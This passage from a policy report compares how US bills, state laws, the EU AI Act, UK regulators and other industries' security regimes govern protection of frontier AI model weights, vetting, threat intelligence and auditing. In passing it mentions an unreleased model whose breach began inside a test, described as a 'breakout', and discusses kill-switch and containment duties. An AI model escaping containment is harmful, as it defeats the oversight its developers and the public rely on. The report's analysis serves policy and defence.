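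The three proposals differ on who should evaluate developers. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, with access to models before any deployment, including internal use. MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave testing to independent organisations. MONITOR would also require a licence before release, which Hashim and colleagues regard as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would grant the widest powers of the three. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

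The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November, would require developers to show each new model to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, before release, along with information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to examine the model, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. The NSA would examine whether the model could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. The review would not cover whether a foreign service could steal the model, although the NSA knows more than most agencies about how states steal secrets.

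The AI Kill Switch Act's definitions would probably exclude the breach that prompted the bill. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, with penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to other parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, and it began inside a test, where containment matters most.

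Democrats will control both chambers from January, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts that they will try to pass binding rules, perhaps with some Republican help. By Lau and colleagues' count, they will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House but not to override a veto, which takes two thirds of each chamber, and Trump has opposed anything that might hold the industry back. The three bills with Republican co-sponsors or co-authors (SAFE, American AI Security and Kill Switch) may therefore matter more than their details suggest. Congress also has to decide whether federal rules would displace state laws, which contain most of the binding American requirements.

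### State laws and state attorneys general

California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes, among other things, the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

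SB 53 does not specify how good a developer's security practices must be. A developer whose security would stop only ordinary professional hackers could comply by describing that security accurately. A developer may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore makes a company's voluntary promises binding only while the company keeps them on its website. The law would have made Anthropic explain its decision to exclude sophisticated insiders from its security standard, but would not have prevented the decision.

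The reporting duty also leaves out some thefts of model weights. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that discovers a spy copied its weights last month doesn't have to report it under that heading if there are no known victims.

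New York rewrote its RAISE Act to resemble California's law before it could take effect. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, at 72 hours, and the state is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois has its own statute, SB 315. ARI counts three states with laws that require safety frameworks, and criticizes such laws for not guaranteeing that the frameworks are adequate. Its blueprint calls for a federal regulator to set minimum standards for them. But model theft is not among the five risks that ARI wants every framework to address, which range from biological weapons to manipulation.

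Two other Californian bills deal with verification. SB 813, as first introduced, proposed that the attorney general license private bodies to certify developers. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. These bills might make it easier to check developers, but neither proposed a security standard to check them against.

So far, state attorneys general have done more with general laws than with these new ones. On 3 August, 15 of them asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident and warned that it might have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 20 August. California's opened an investigation in early September and issued his own subpoena on 30 September (Dempsey, *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*). Eight states have also sued OpenAI, but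 over the safety and mental health of young users rather than security.

The investigations show that a state doesn't need an AI statute to obtain a developer's records. But the attorneys general knew whom to question and about what because Hugging Face had discovered a break-in and disclosed it. None of them has a standing right to inspect a developer that has had no known incident.

### What the European Union can demand

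The European Union's AI Act is the most direct source of authority to set and enforce security requirements. Article 55 requires the developer of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The requirement applies to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, regardless of nationality.

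"Adequate" is a typical outcome-based requirement, so developers need guidance on what it means. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, provides that guidance. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

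Under that chapter, each developer should first write a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop. The list must include insiders and non-state outsiders. This roughly matches RAND's SL3 and means a signatory can't simply exclude sophisticated insiders. The Code then lists much more specific measures that the developer should take or replace with equally effective ones. The company should keep a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypt the weights in storage, watch for copying to unmanaged devices, screen people who have access, and hire outside security reviewers where its own staff lack the expertise. The Code does not require a defence against the leading state-backed groups.

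The Code also covers thefts that have not become public. A signatory should send the Commission an initial report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, even if no one has been hurt. The Code lists copying of the weights as an example of such a breach.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to fix its security or withdraw the model. It can also impose a fine.

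The size of a fine matters because a penalty has to change the sum that a developer does when it decides how much to spend. In the invented example of the previous section, a developer would be about $94 million worse off if it spent what was best for society on security, and not just what was best for itself. Suppose that it faces a penalty of F million dollars for underspending and thinks that the chance of being caught is p. It will spend the full amount only if

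p × F > 94

A Californian penalty of $1 million can't satisfy this condition, however likely detection is, unless the state proves nearly a hundred separate violations. For a developer with worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine is $600 million, and a 16% chance of paying it would be enough. But the Commission may well never impose the maximum. It would also need inspectors who could tell security that costs $53 million from security that costs $190 million, and a developer may guess that the Commission has few such inspectors.

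OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office and the public. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. One reason for doubt is that the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The Code asks signatories to protect their models throughout development, but a company could argue that the law does not cover a breakout by a purely internal model, a weakness the Kill Switch Act shares.

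### The United Kingdom's tester and its data regulator

The British government has an experienced tester with no power to compel, and a regulator that has such power but only over personal data.

The AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with developers, much as CAISI does. It can tell a company that its safeguards are weak, but it can't order the company to improve them or keep the model off the market.

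The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which requires companies to keep personal data secure. For a frontier developer, this duty extends to training data and models, because data scraped from the web contains names, email signatures and sometimes passwords, and researchers have extracted some of it from finished models. In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, had made or promised changes to their data protection practices. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO had also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about recent testing of AI agents. The ICO warned that an agent's autonomy does not excuse breaking the law.

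The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can act on a theft if it involved personal data or put such data at risk. If an attacker copied a database of users' conversations from a developer's British office, the ICO could investigate and fine the company. If the attacker took only the model weights, the ICO would first have to show that the weights contained personal data or that the same weakness had put such data at risk. The theft of an algorithmic secret would usually fall outside its remit.

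### Who answers for the vendors?

Almost all of these rules bind the company that develops the model. Suppose a labelling firm abroad prepared part of the training data, the weights are stored in a rented data centre, and a small testing firm has been attacking the model's safeguards. SB 53 applies to companies that train models above a certain size, so it covers neither the labelling firm nor the tester, and it covers the data centre's owner only if that company trains such models itself. Article 55 applies to the provider of the model. The accord applies to its six signatories, which do not include Amazon or Microsoft, two of the largest companies that rent computing power to developers. The pending bills, as currently written, would also mostly bind developers. The Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and brought in at least $500 million in the previous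 year, and ARI's blueprint has similar thresholds for computing power and spending.

Some general laws apply to vendors. British and European data protection law binds companies that process personal data on behalf of others, so a labelling firm that reads users' conversations has its own legal duties, at least for those conversations. The FTC could pursue a testing firm that lied about its security. Some countries also have cybersecurity laws for cloud companies, although these weren't written with model weights in mind. None of these laws sets a standard for how well a vendor must guard a frontier model.

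Legislators may have left vendors out deliberately, because a developer knows which of its suppliers hold something valuable, while a state office would struggle to list them. The AI Act seems to rely on the developer's knowledge when it makes the developer responsible for its model's physical infrastructure, including buildings someone else owns. The developer then has to pass this duty on to the owner by contract. But if a regulator finds a fault in the building, it can punish only the developer, which may have no right to enter the affected room and no other data centre to move to.

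In the spring of 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview. Under SB 53, California's attorney general could ask Anthropic whether it had followed its published framework, but the Act gives him no basis for questioning the contractor.

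## How does security governance differ between government and private companies?

If that contractor had been handling classified documents for the US government, federal officials would have had the right to question it. They would also have investigated its staff and approved its computers before giving it any of the documents.

The National Industrial Security Program (NISP) gives officials these powers to protect classified information that the government shares with private firms. A commercial AI developer may instead rely on its own policy and hired auditors. One company can use both arrangements, because clearance for one building doesn't give the government any say over another. A developer with a defence contract might follow the NISP in one building and its own policy next door, where it keeps its commercial model weights.

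### A cleared contractor and a commercial developer

A small software firm that wins a contract to analyse Secret satellite images, for example, takes on duties from a 1993 executive order, a federal regulation that sets the detailed rules, and the contract itself. The firm first needs a facility clearance, an official finding that the company is fit to hold classified information. A government agency or an already cleared company must sponsor the firm for this clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then examines the firm's owners for foreign influence and investigates its senior managers.

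Each analyst who will see the images also needs a personnel clearance. In the process Gekker and colleagues describe, investigators look into an applicant's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment, past jobs and social media. They take fingerprints and may ask for a polygraph test, and lying to them can be a crime. After granting a clearance, the government keeps checking criminal, financial and terrorism databases. Even with a clearance, analysts see only what their work requires.

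The government also prescribes how the firm must protect the images. It classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage a leak could do, and the rules get stricter at each level. The rules cover, for example, which safes the firm may use and which foreign trips its staff must report. A federal official must authorise a computer system before anyone loads an image onto it.

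A commercial developer's leadership mostly sets its own security policy, and customers add terms by contract. Customers who want proof often ask for a SOC 2 report, which comes from an audit under a scheme of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The developer describes its controls, and an accounting firm that it chooses and pays examines whether they meet the institute's criteria. In the fuller version of the audit, the accountants also check whether the controls worked over a period of months. For example, if the developer claims that managers review access rights every quarter, the auditor asks for records of the reviews. This exposes companies that don't do what they say, but it doesn't test whether quarterly reviews would stop a foreign intelligence service.

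| | Cleared contractor | Commercial AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Executive order, federal regulation and contract | Company policy, customer contracts, fear of lawsuits, and a few new AI laws |
| Who accepts the remaining risk | A federal official | The company's leadership |
| Staff vetting | Government investigation, then continuous checks | Usually criminal records and past employment |
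| Intelligence on attackers | Can include classified reports | Mostly commercial reports, public warnings and the company's own logs |
| Approval of systems | Federal authorisation before use | Internal decision, with auditors usually arriving later |
| Penalty for the firm | Loss of clearance and of the work that needs it | Lost customers, lawsuits, and fines where a law applies |
| Penalty for a person | Loss of clearance, dismissal, possibly prison | Dismissal or a lawsuit, and possibly prison for theft |

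The second row of the table probably matters most. No system is perfectly secure, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. For the satellite images, that person works for the government that owns the secrets and would suffer most from a leak. At an AI developer, the company's leaders decide. Even if the developer copied every NISP control, its chief executive would still be accepting risks on behalf of outsiders who had no say.

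Penalties in government and private companies differ more for conduct short of theft than for theft itself. Mitch and colleagues note that people who intentionally mishandle or disclose classified information can go to prison. People who steal trade secrets can too, and a court convicted a former Google engineer of taking thousands of pages of AI secrets for China's benefit. But an analyst who knowingly takes Secret files home without permission to finish some work can face charges even if nobody else reads them. An engineer who copied model weights to a home computer for the same reason would probably just lose the job.

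Losing its clearance harms a company only if it needs government work. Mitch and colleagues note that a firm that doesn't depend on government contracts can leave the programme if the rules become too burdensome. Most frontier developers earn their money elsewhere. The government has power over a contractor because it owns the information the contractor holds and can take it back. It doesn't own a developer's weights, so it would need a new law, or a contract the developer badly wanted, to impose similar rules on them.

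Mitch and colleagues could not confirm that stricter systems are more secure, because there is little public data on how well companies under any of the regimes they studied resist attack.

### What developers cannot buy

A developer can write strict rules for itself and pay auditors to check them. Two studies provide much of the evidence about what it still lacks.

Mitch and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with federal officials, people in the AI industry and security experts between January and March 2025. They asked which of RAND's security measures were hardest to put in place and where government help would be most valuable. People asked what help they would like will probably name something, so the interviews are better evidence about which kinds of help matter than about whether developers need help at all. The team also approached several dozen federal experts, some of whom were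 reluctant to talk while a new administration was taking over.

The second study is the 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues. They began with five interviews, from 30 invitations, and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts rated the effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the serious efforts already under way. The team then calculated

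cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

A project can score badly here because it is difficult or because many people are already working on it.

Small differences in rank by importance score mean very little. Before averaging the experts' ratings, the team converted the 1 to 5 scale into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. If ten experts all rate a project 4, it scores 10, but if three of them rate it 5 instead, it scores 37. With so few participants, a couple of 5s can move a project far up the list. The workshop only chose and ranked the topics. Individual authors wrote the detailed recommendations, drawing on their own knowledge.

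Four of the 68 projects bear directly on what governments might offer:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Spread of the 1–5 ratings (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government shares intelligence on threats with developers | 46.75 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Government and developers invest together in security | 38.50 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Government helps to vet staff in sensitive jobs | 24.20 | 0.48 | 1.13 |
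| Experts write specifications for top-tier attack tests | 18.00 | 1.27 | 1.22 |

The average spread across all projects was 0.89, so the experts agreed fairly closely about intelligence-sharing and were unusually divided about vetting and attack tests. Intelligence-sharing has a low cost-effectiveness score despite its importance. Its combined penalty for effort and existing work, inferred from the formula, is more than six times that of staff vetting. This may simply be because others are already working on it.

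Government help matters most at the top of RAND's security scale. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a developer could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, while SL5 would take five years or more. The government's help would include secure sites and counterintelligence officers to detect foreign infiltration.

#### Intelligence on attackers

Governments spy on other governments, which a security company can't lawfully do on a similar scale. Mitch and colleagues sort the resulting intelligence into three kinds. Tactical intelligence covers details such as the internet address an attacker is using today. Operational intelligence covers a whole campaign and its methods. Strategic intelligence covers which states want a company's models and how hard they are trying to get them.

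One industry interviewee complained that the government shares too much tactical data, which companies can often find for themselves, and too few of the assessments that would help executives make decisions. The lack of assessments is a serious gap because a real developer, unlike the one in the earlier worked example, has to guess its risk of theft, and an intelligence agency may be able to make a better guess. Interviewees also said that some government information was irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that the number of agencies to deal with was confusing.

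Secrecy is one obstacle to sharing government intelligence with developers. A developer's head of security may need a clearance and a specially protected room to read a classified report, and then can't share it with the uncleared engineers who would fix the problem. An agency can instead write a "tearline", a declassified version that leaves out the sensitive sources.

Mitch and colleagues sketch how this could work during a phishing campaign, in which attackers send fake messages to trick staff into giving them access. The intelligence agencies write a tearline and send it to a single lead agency, which passes it to the developers. The developers' security teams search their systems for traces of the campaign and report the results, even if they find nothing. The lead agency removes the companies' names and returns the combined results to the intelligence agencies. It also gives more detail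 to any developer that found traces. Banerjee and Aarne also want the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre through which developers and national security agencies would warn each other.

Companies may not use new channels for threat intelligence, though. A 2019 survey cited by Mitch and colleagues found that at most 18% of security staff who used threat intelligence relied mainly on a government programme for it. Some big technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, already take part in classified exchanges. Participation is probably lowest among newer developers and vendors too small for agencies to know about.

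#### Vetting that goes beyond a criminal record

An ordinary commercial background check covers criminal records and past employment. Gekker and colleagues argue that this is too little. They cite the Google engineer, and North Korean operatives who have used stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get remote jobs at American companies.

Fingerprinting and in-person interviews would probably expose someone using a stolen identity, but they would do much less to stop an engineer who joined under their real identity and decided to steal years later. Continuous checks might reveal unexplained money, but limiting what any one employee can copy seems a more reliable defence.

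Mitch and colleagues describe three ways the government could help developers vet their staff. It could extend full security clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs, even if they don't work on a federal contract. It could carry out only parts of the clearance investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services, and let the developer decide what to do with the findings. Or the developer could submit names for screening against security databases and get back only a pass or fail result.

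The chemical industry had a scheme similar to the last option. It identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to chemical facilities, but its legal authority expired in 2023. Database screening can flag innocent people because of old or incomplete records, and it will usually miss an employee who is merely careless.

#### Red teams that imitate states

A red team attacks an organisation with its permission, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Some government red teams use classified reports about how China or Russia operates, and they can take their time. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, once spent eight months assessing one federal agency. Commercial tests typically last two or three months, judging by the testing firms' websites that Mitch and colleagues reviewed.

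According to Gekker and colleagues, commercial teams can imitate criminals and some of the more capable institutions, but none can fully imitate a top state. As a partial substitute, they suggest that the developer give testers advantages a state might have gained for itself, such as an insider's password, a route into the network, entry to the building and full knowledge of the system. The test then measures what an attacker could do from there. This seems sensible, but somebody still has to know how a state would behave once inside, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. Irregular also sells this kind of work, so the conflict of interest described earlier is particularly relevant here.

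Banerjee and Aarne would have teams from the intelligence agencies attack a developer's infrastructure, while private machine learning specialists try to poison its models. This division matches what each group knows best.

The government may not have enough testers. Mitch and colleagues report chronic staffing problems and heavy demand from the military, and CISA lost red-team staff in early 2025. Developers may also hesitate to let officials into their networks because they fear exposing trade secrets or inviting more scrutiny. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which the government's attackers and the developer's defenders work together openly.

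That would build trust but leave open who sees the results. A developer will be more candid with testers who can't pass their findings to an enforcer, but then the enforcer learns nothing from the best test anyone has run.

### Should developers copy the government's methods?

Gekker and colleagues argue that developers increasingly face the same kinds of threat as defence contractors, which suggests they should adopt the contractors' security measures. The argument is convincing for the few people and machines that can access the model weights, but it gets weaker as the rules extend to the rest of the company.

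#### Foreign-born staff

Full clearances would require US citizenship, and AI research relies heavily on people born elsewhere. A developer that required clearances for all research jobs would lose some of its best staff, perhaps to foreign rivals. Anthropic faced a limited version of this problem in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order covered even its own foreign employees until Lutnick exempted them.

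A partial investigation without a formal clearance could cover foreign nationals, so the citizenship rule isn't insurmountable. Such an investigation would need new legal authority, and American investigators would presumably struggle to check someone's past in China. A developer can also reduce the number of people who need vetting by limiting who can copy the weights. If only 40 of a hypothetical developer's 3,000 employees can do so, it can investigate just those 40. Limiting access works much less well for algorithmic secrets, which hundreds of researchers may know.

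#### The speed of research

DCSA already has a substantial backlog of investigations, and investigating thousands of AI researchers would add to it. Prior approval of systems could cause even longer delays, because developers constantly change their training software. Slow approval can damage security as well as research. Mitch and colleagues mention that when the federal programme for authorising cloud services fell behind, some agencies used unauthorised services.

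Some of this delay is avoidable. New employees can begin with less sensitive work while they wait. An official could approve the protected environment around the weights once, then let researchers change their experiments inside it without further approval unless a change affected the protections. The remaining delay would put a developer at less of a disadvantage if every American developer faced it, although that wouldn't help against competitors abroad.

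#### Open collaboration

Researchers often get ideas from colleagues working on something else, and a strict "need to know" rule is designed to prevent that exchange. Gekker and colleagues, who favour the rule, acknowledge that excessive personnel security can slow research, deter talented people and leave the company dependent on a few individuals.

The best reply is that weights and ideas need different treatment. Researchers can run experiments on a model without being able to copy it, so a developer can restrict access to the weights without stopping anyone from discussing the results. A training method is harder to protect, because discussing it reveals it. Developers would have to choose a few methods important enough to keep secret despite the loss of open discussion, and accept that others will leak.

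#### Cost

Many small defence contractors, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, say that the security rules are a serious barrier. They have to keep paying for upgrades, assessments and training, and Mitch and colleagues report that some give up defence work. A testing firm with 30 employees may not be able to afford a security department, even though a frontier developer can. If developers imposed the full set of government rules on all their vendors, they might therefore have fewer to choose from.

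The government has responded to small contractors with free advice and training. Gekker and colleagues propose that it also share the cost of security that mainly protects the public. In the earlier worked example, the extra security reduced the expected harm to outsiders by about $389 million but left the developer $94 million worse off. Taxpayers could cover that loss and the public would still be about $295 million better off. However, they would be subsidising some of the richest companies in the world, and they would need a way to check that the money had improved security.

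#### The government's own failures

Edward Snowden was a contractor with a Top Secret clearance when he copied a huge number of NSA documents, which he leaked in 2013. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on more than 21 million people. Given these breaches, it is unclear why AI developers should take security lessons from the government.

These failures show that clearances and prescribed controls are not enough. The methods may still help, since the government is among the most attractive targets in the world and might have lost far more without them. A fair test would compare organisations that face similar attackers, some that use these methods and some that don't, but nobody seems to have the data.

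Vetting files on people with access to a frontier model's weights could be stolen, as the investigation records were. A record of their debts, illnesses and foreign relatives would be extremely useful to a spy looking for someone to blackmail. If the government vets these people, it should keep as little information as possible and tell the developer no more than it needs to know, which is a good argument for the simple pass or fail.

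CISA's eight-month exercise is a more encouraging example. The red team compromised the federal agency's network, but the agency learned that its defences were weak from people on its side. A developer could copy that practice without giving any researcher a clearance.

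## What do other industries show about who should write the rules and who should check them?

For decades, American agencies and industry bodies have set security rules for private companies in sectors from nuclear power to online shopping. Their records are probably the best available evidence on who should govern security at AI developers, and much of that evidence concerns failures.

Mitch and colleagues compared regimes for electricity, nuclear reactors, chemical plants, health records, payment cards, classified contracts, other sensitive defence work, and the cloud services that federal agencies use. One of their tables has eight regimes, but they write of seven and leave the cloud programme out of their main comparison.

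Mitch and colleagues picked regimes that mainly bind organisations outside government and that differ in who leads them, what they protect, whether participation is voluntary, and how they get companies to comply. Such a varied sample is much better for discovering which designs exist than for ranking them, because a nuclear plant and an online shop differ in so many other ways. They also warn that some features of these regimes are political compromises from when the regimes were created, and they had too little data to firmly conclude which approach gives the best security.

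Their main finding is that compliance requires the three powers of security authority and a fourth element, a leader with the means to use them. Lawmakers can easily neglect the leader's means, since a statute can create a power without funding its use.

| Regime | Who sets the rules | Who checks | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity grid | NERC, an industry body, with federal approval | NERC and the federal energy regulator | NERC and the federal energy regulator |
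| Defence contractors | Defense Department | At first the contractors themselves, now outside assessors for many | Defense Department, through contracts |
| Payment cards | A council of card brands | The shops themselves, scanning firms, and auditors for large businesses | Banks and card brands |
| Health records | Health department | The department's Office for Civil Rights | The same office, or the Justice Department for crimes |
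| Chemical plants, until 2023 | Department of Homeland Security | The same department | The same department |
| Federal cloud services | General Services Administration | Outside assessors | Federal officials, who can withdraw authorisation |

### Forty years of voluntary rules for the grid

Utilities share electricity when demand is high, so a company that neglects its equipment or security can cause outages for its neighbours too. NERC relied on voluntary standards to prevent this until Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, after the 2003 blackout. The Act let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) make the standards binding.

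The law dealt with enforcement but left the industry writing the rules. In a 2019 review, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the grid's cybersecurity standards didn't fully cover the practices a leading standards organisation recommended. Mitch and colleagues take this as a sign that industry-written rules may be less strict. One review of one industry is weak evidence for that, and the government shares the blame because FERC had approved the standards. If AI developers drafted rules for an agency to approve, the agency would need enough expertise to notice what they had left out.

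Frontier AI also has a weakest-link problem, since a thief may need to steal only one model. In the earlier worked example, a developer that spent nothing on security had a 20% chance of losing its weights, while one that spent the best amount for society had a 1% chance. Suppose there are five such developers and the thefts are independent. If all five spend the best amount, the chance that at least one loses its weights is 4.9%. If one of them spends nothing, the chance is about 23%. Even if the other four eliminated their own risk, the chance would still be 20%.

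However, a utility could lose power because of a neighbouring utility's neglect, so careful utilities had a strong reason to want binding rules. An AI developer suffers much less when someone steals a rival's model. It may face a new competitor running the stolen model, and the public may trust the whole industry less, but its own systems keep working. AI developers may therefore be slower than utilities were to ask for a law that binds them all.

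### Taking contractors at their word

Many defence contractors hold sensitive but unclassified information. A Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) clause in their contracts requires them to protect it. At first the Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own compliance.

In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found that they had not consistently put the required controls in place. Mitch and colleagues list missing multifactor authentication, poor management of known vulnerabilities, and weak protection of the sensitive information itself. These contractors had promised to protect information that foreign states very much want to steal. Some still lacked multifactor authentication, which is included even in SL1, the lowest level on RAND's scale.

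The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under its second version, many contractors must pass an independent assessment before they can win a contract. The Pentagon published the programme's final rule in October 2024, more than five years after the audit.

The problems seem to have continued. MeriTalk reports that a later audit of ten academic and industry partners that do military research found four that did not enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords, and three that did not address vulnerabilities promptly. The DoD Office of Inspector General lists two recommendations from the 2019 audit as open, including one for a policy covering all networks that hold the department's information.

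Neither audit shows how common these failures were across the industry, but they show that a signed promise is poor evidence of security, even when a company could lose its contracts for breaking it. California's SB 53 depends on similar trust, since no state official routinely visits developers to check whether they follow the practices they publish.

It's too early to say how much the outside assessments will help. The payment card industry has relied on outside checks for much longer, and its experience suggests that formal independence is not enough.

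### Scanners that shops hire

Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB formed a council that maintains the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its 12 main requirements cover areas such as network security, access control and testing.

The card brands enforce PCI DSS through banks. A shop has to show the bank that handles its card transactions that it complies, or it can lose its account. The bank in turn reports to the card brands to keep its membership. Mitch and colleagues write that enforcement of both PCI DSS and the grid's rules still depends on powers the government has authorised. That describes the grid much better than payment cards, because federal law doesn't require companies to follow PCI DSS, although some state laws refer to it. The brands have power mainly because shops need to accept their cards.

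Card companies' checks on shops are weaker than their power to punish them. Every shop fills in a questionnaire about its own security and has a scanning company probe its website from outside every quarter. On-site audits are for businesses with more than about a million card transactions a year, and some of those can avoid one. The card industry's standards council tests scanning companies before it approves them, but each shop chooses and pays its own.

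Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested how strict the scanners were. They built a fake online shop with 35 security flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle find from outside. They ordered scans from six services, four of which the council had approved. After each scan, they fixed only what the service insisted on and had the shop scanned again until it passed.

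| Scanning service | Advertised price per year | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved service A | $2,190 | 21 | 7 |
| Approved service B | $250 | 16 | 15 |
| Approved services C and D, which share a scanner | $2,995 and $495 | 17 | 18 |
| Unapproved service E | $236 | 16 | 20 |
| Unapproved service F | $804 | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. None noticed that it sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection. All six noticed that anyone on the internet could reach its database, which is an automatic failure under the council's guidelines, but four passed it anyway. The most expensive service left more flaws in place than the cheapest approved one, so price was a poor guide to quality.

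Some flaws are hard to find from outside, which may excuse the scanners for missing them, but it doesn't explain why a service would certify a shop after finding its open database. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that a strict scanning service may lose customers who get frustrated when they fail.

The researchers also ran a gentler scan of 1,203 real shopping and payment sites, and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. They assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because banks require it, but didn't confirm this for each one. The most common of these flaws, found on 63% of sites, was a missing check on code loaded from elsewhere, which takes an attacker some effort to exploit. Only 14% of the sites sent sensitive information unencrypted, and none left its database open with a default password.

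The questionnaires don't make up for the weak scans. A scanner could check the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the most comprehensive questionnaire for shops. Lying on a questionnaire seems to carry no direct legal penalty, although a card brand may fine a shop if its failure to comply leads to a breach. In 2013, thieves stole the details of 40 million cards from the retailer Target, which had been marked compliant.

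The council told the researchers that it keeps changing its tests so that scanners can't game them. It also warns or removes scanners after feedback from their customers, but a shop that passed too easily has little reason to complain.

AI developers have a similar commercial relationship with their auditors, since each company under the White House accord hires its own. An overseer could reduce the problem by choosing the auditor itself or by having developers pay into a common fund. It could also copy the researchers' experiment by building a mock AI company with known weaknesses, sending in the auditors without telling them what to look for, and no longer accepting reports from those that miss too much. The council's approval tests work roughly this way, so the overseer's test would probably have to be harder to make much difference.

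### A public auditor without a budget

A government inspector doesn't lose customers by being strict, but someone still has to pay for the inspections. The oversight of health records shows what can happen when nobody does.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets security rules for health records under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its Office for Civil Rights checks compliance and can impose fines. The department also publishes a list of large data breaches, often called the "wall of shame". This regime is strong on paper, with one department holding all the civil powers.

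The office must oversee more than a million health care providers, insurers and related organisations. Mitch and colleagues report that its investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point numbered 60. That is more than 16,000 organisations for each investigator.

The HHS Office for Civil Rights at first relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread failures to comply, including a lack of basic safeguards. In 2016 and 2017 it audited 166 health organisations and 41 of the outside businesses that handle records for them. At that pace, an average organisation could expect an audit about once every 10,000 years.

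The audits were also shallow. In *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024), the HHS Office of Inspector General found that they had covered only 8 of 180 requirements. Two of the eight concerned administrative security measures, such as risk analysis, and none concerned physical or technical ones. The inspector general still concluded that the Office for Civil Rights had met its legal duty, because the law required only "periodic" audits. Axios' *HHS enforcement of health data privacy is lacking* (2024) adds that the office had no policy for when a bad audit should lead to an investigation.

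The office carried out no more audits through 2020, the last year the inspector general examined. It began none in 2024 either, "due to a lack of financial resources", according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule*. Instead it mostly reacted to complaints and reported breaches. It received 30,256 complaints that year and ended 22 cases with settlements or fines totaling $9.9 million.

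That is less than $10 for each of a million organisations, and an expected penalty that small can't justify much spending on security. The sum leaves out bad publicity and the cost of the repairs that the office required in hundreds of other cases, so the real pressure on a hospital is higher, though most of it comes after something has gone wrong.

Breaches affecting at least 500 people rose by 87% between 2016 and 2022. Weak oversight may have contributed, but ransomware attacks on health care also increased over this period, and the figures can't separate the two effects.

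The office has since widened its audits to physical and technical safeguards and defined when a problem should lead to a further review, the HHS Office of Inspector General recorded in July 2026. However, the inspector general closed another recommendation, for standards to make sure that organisations fix the problems auditors find, as "unimplemented".

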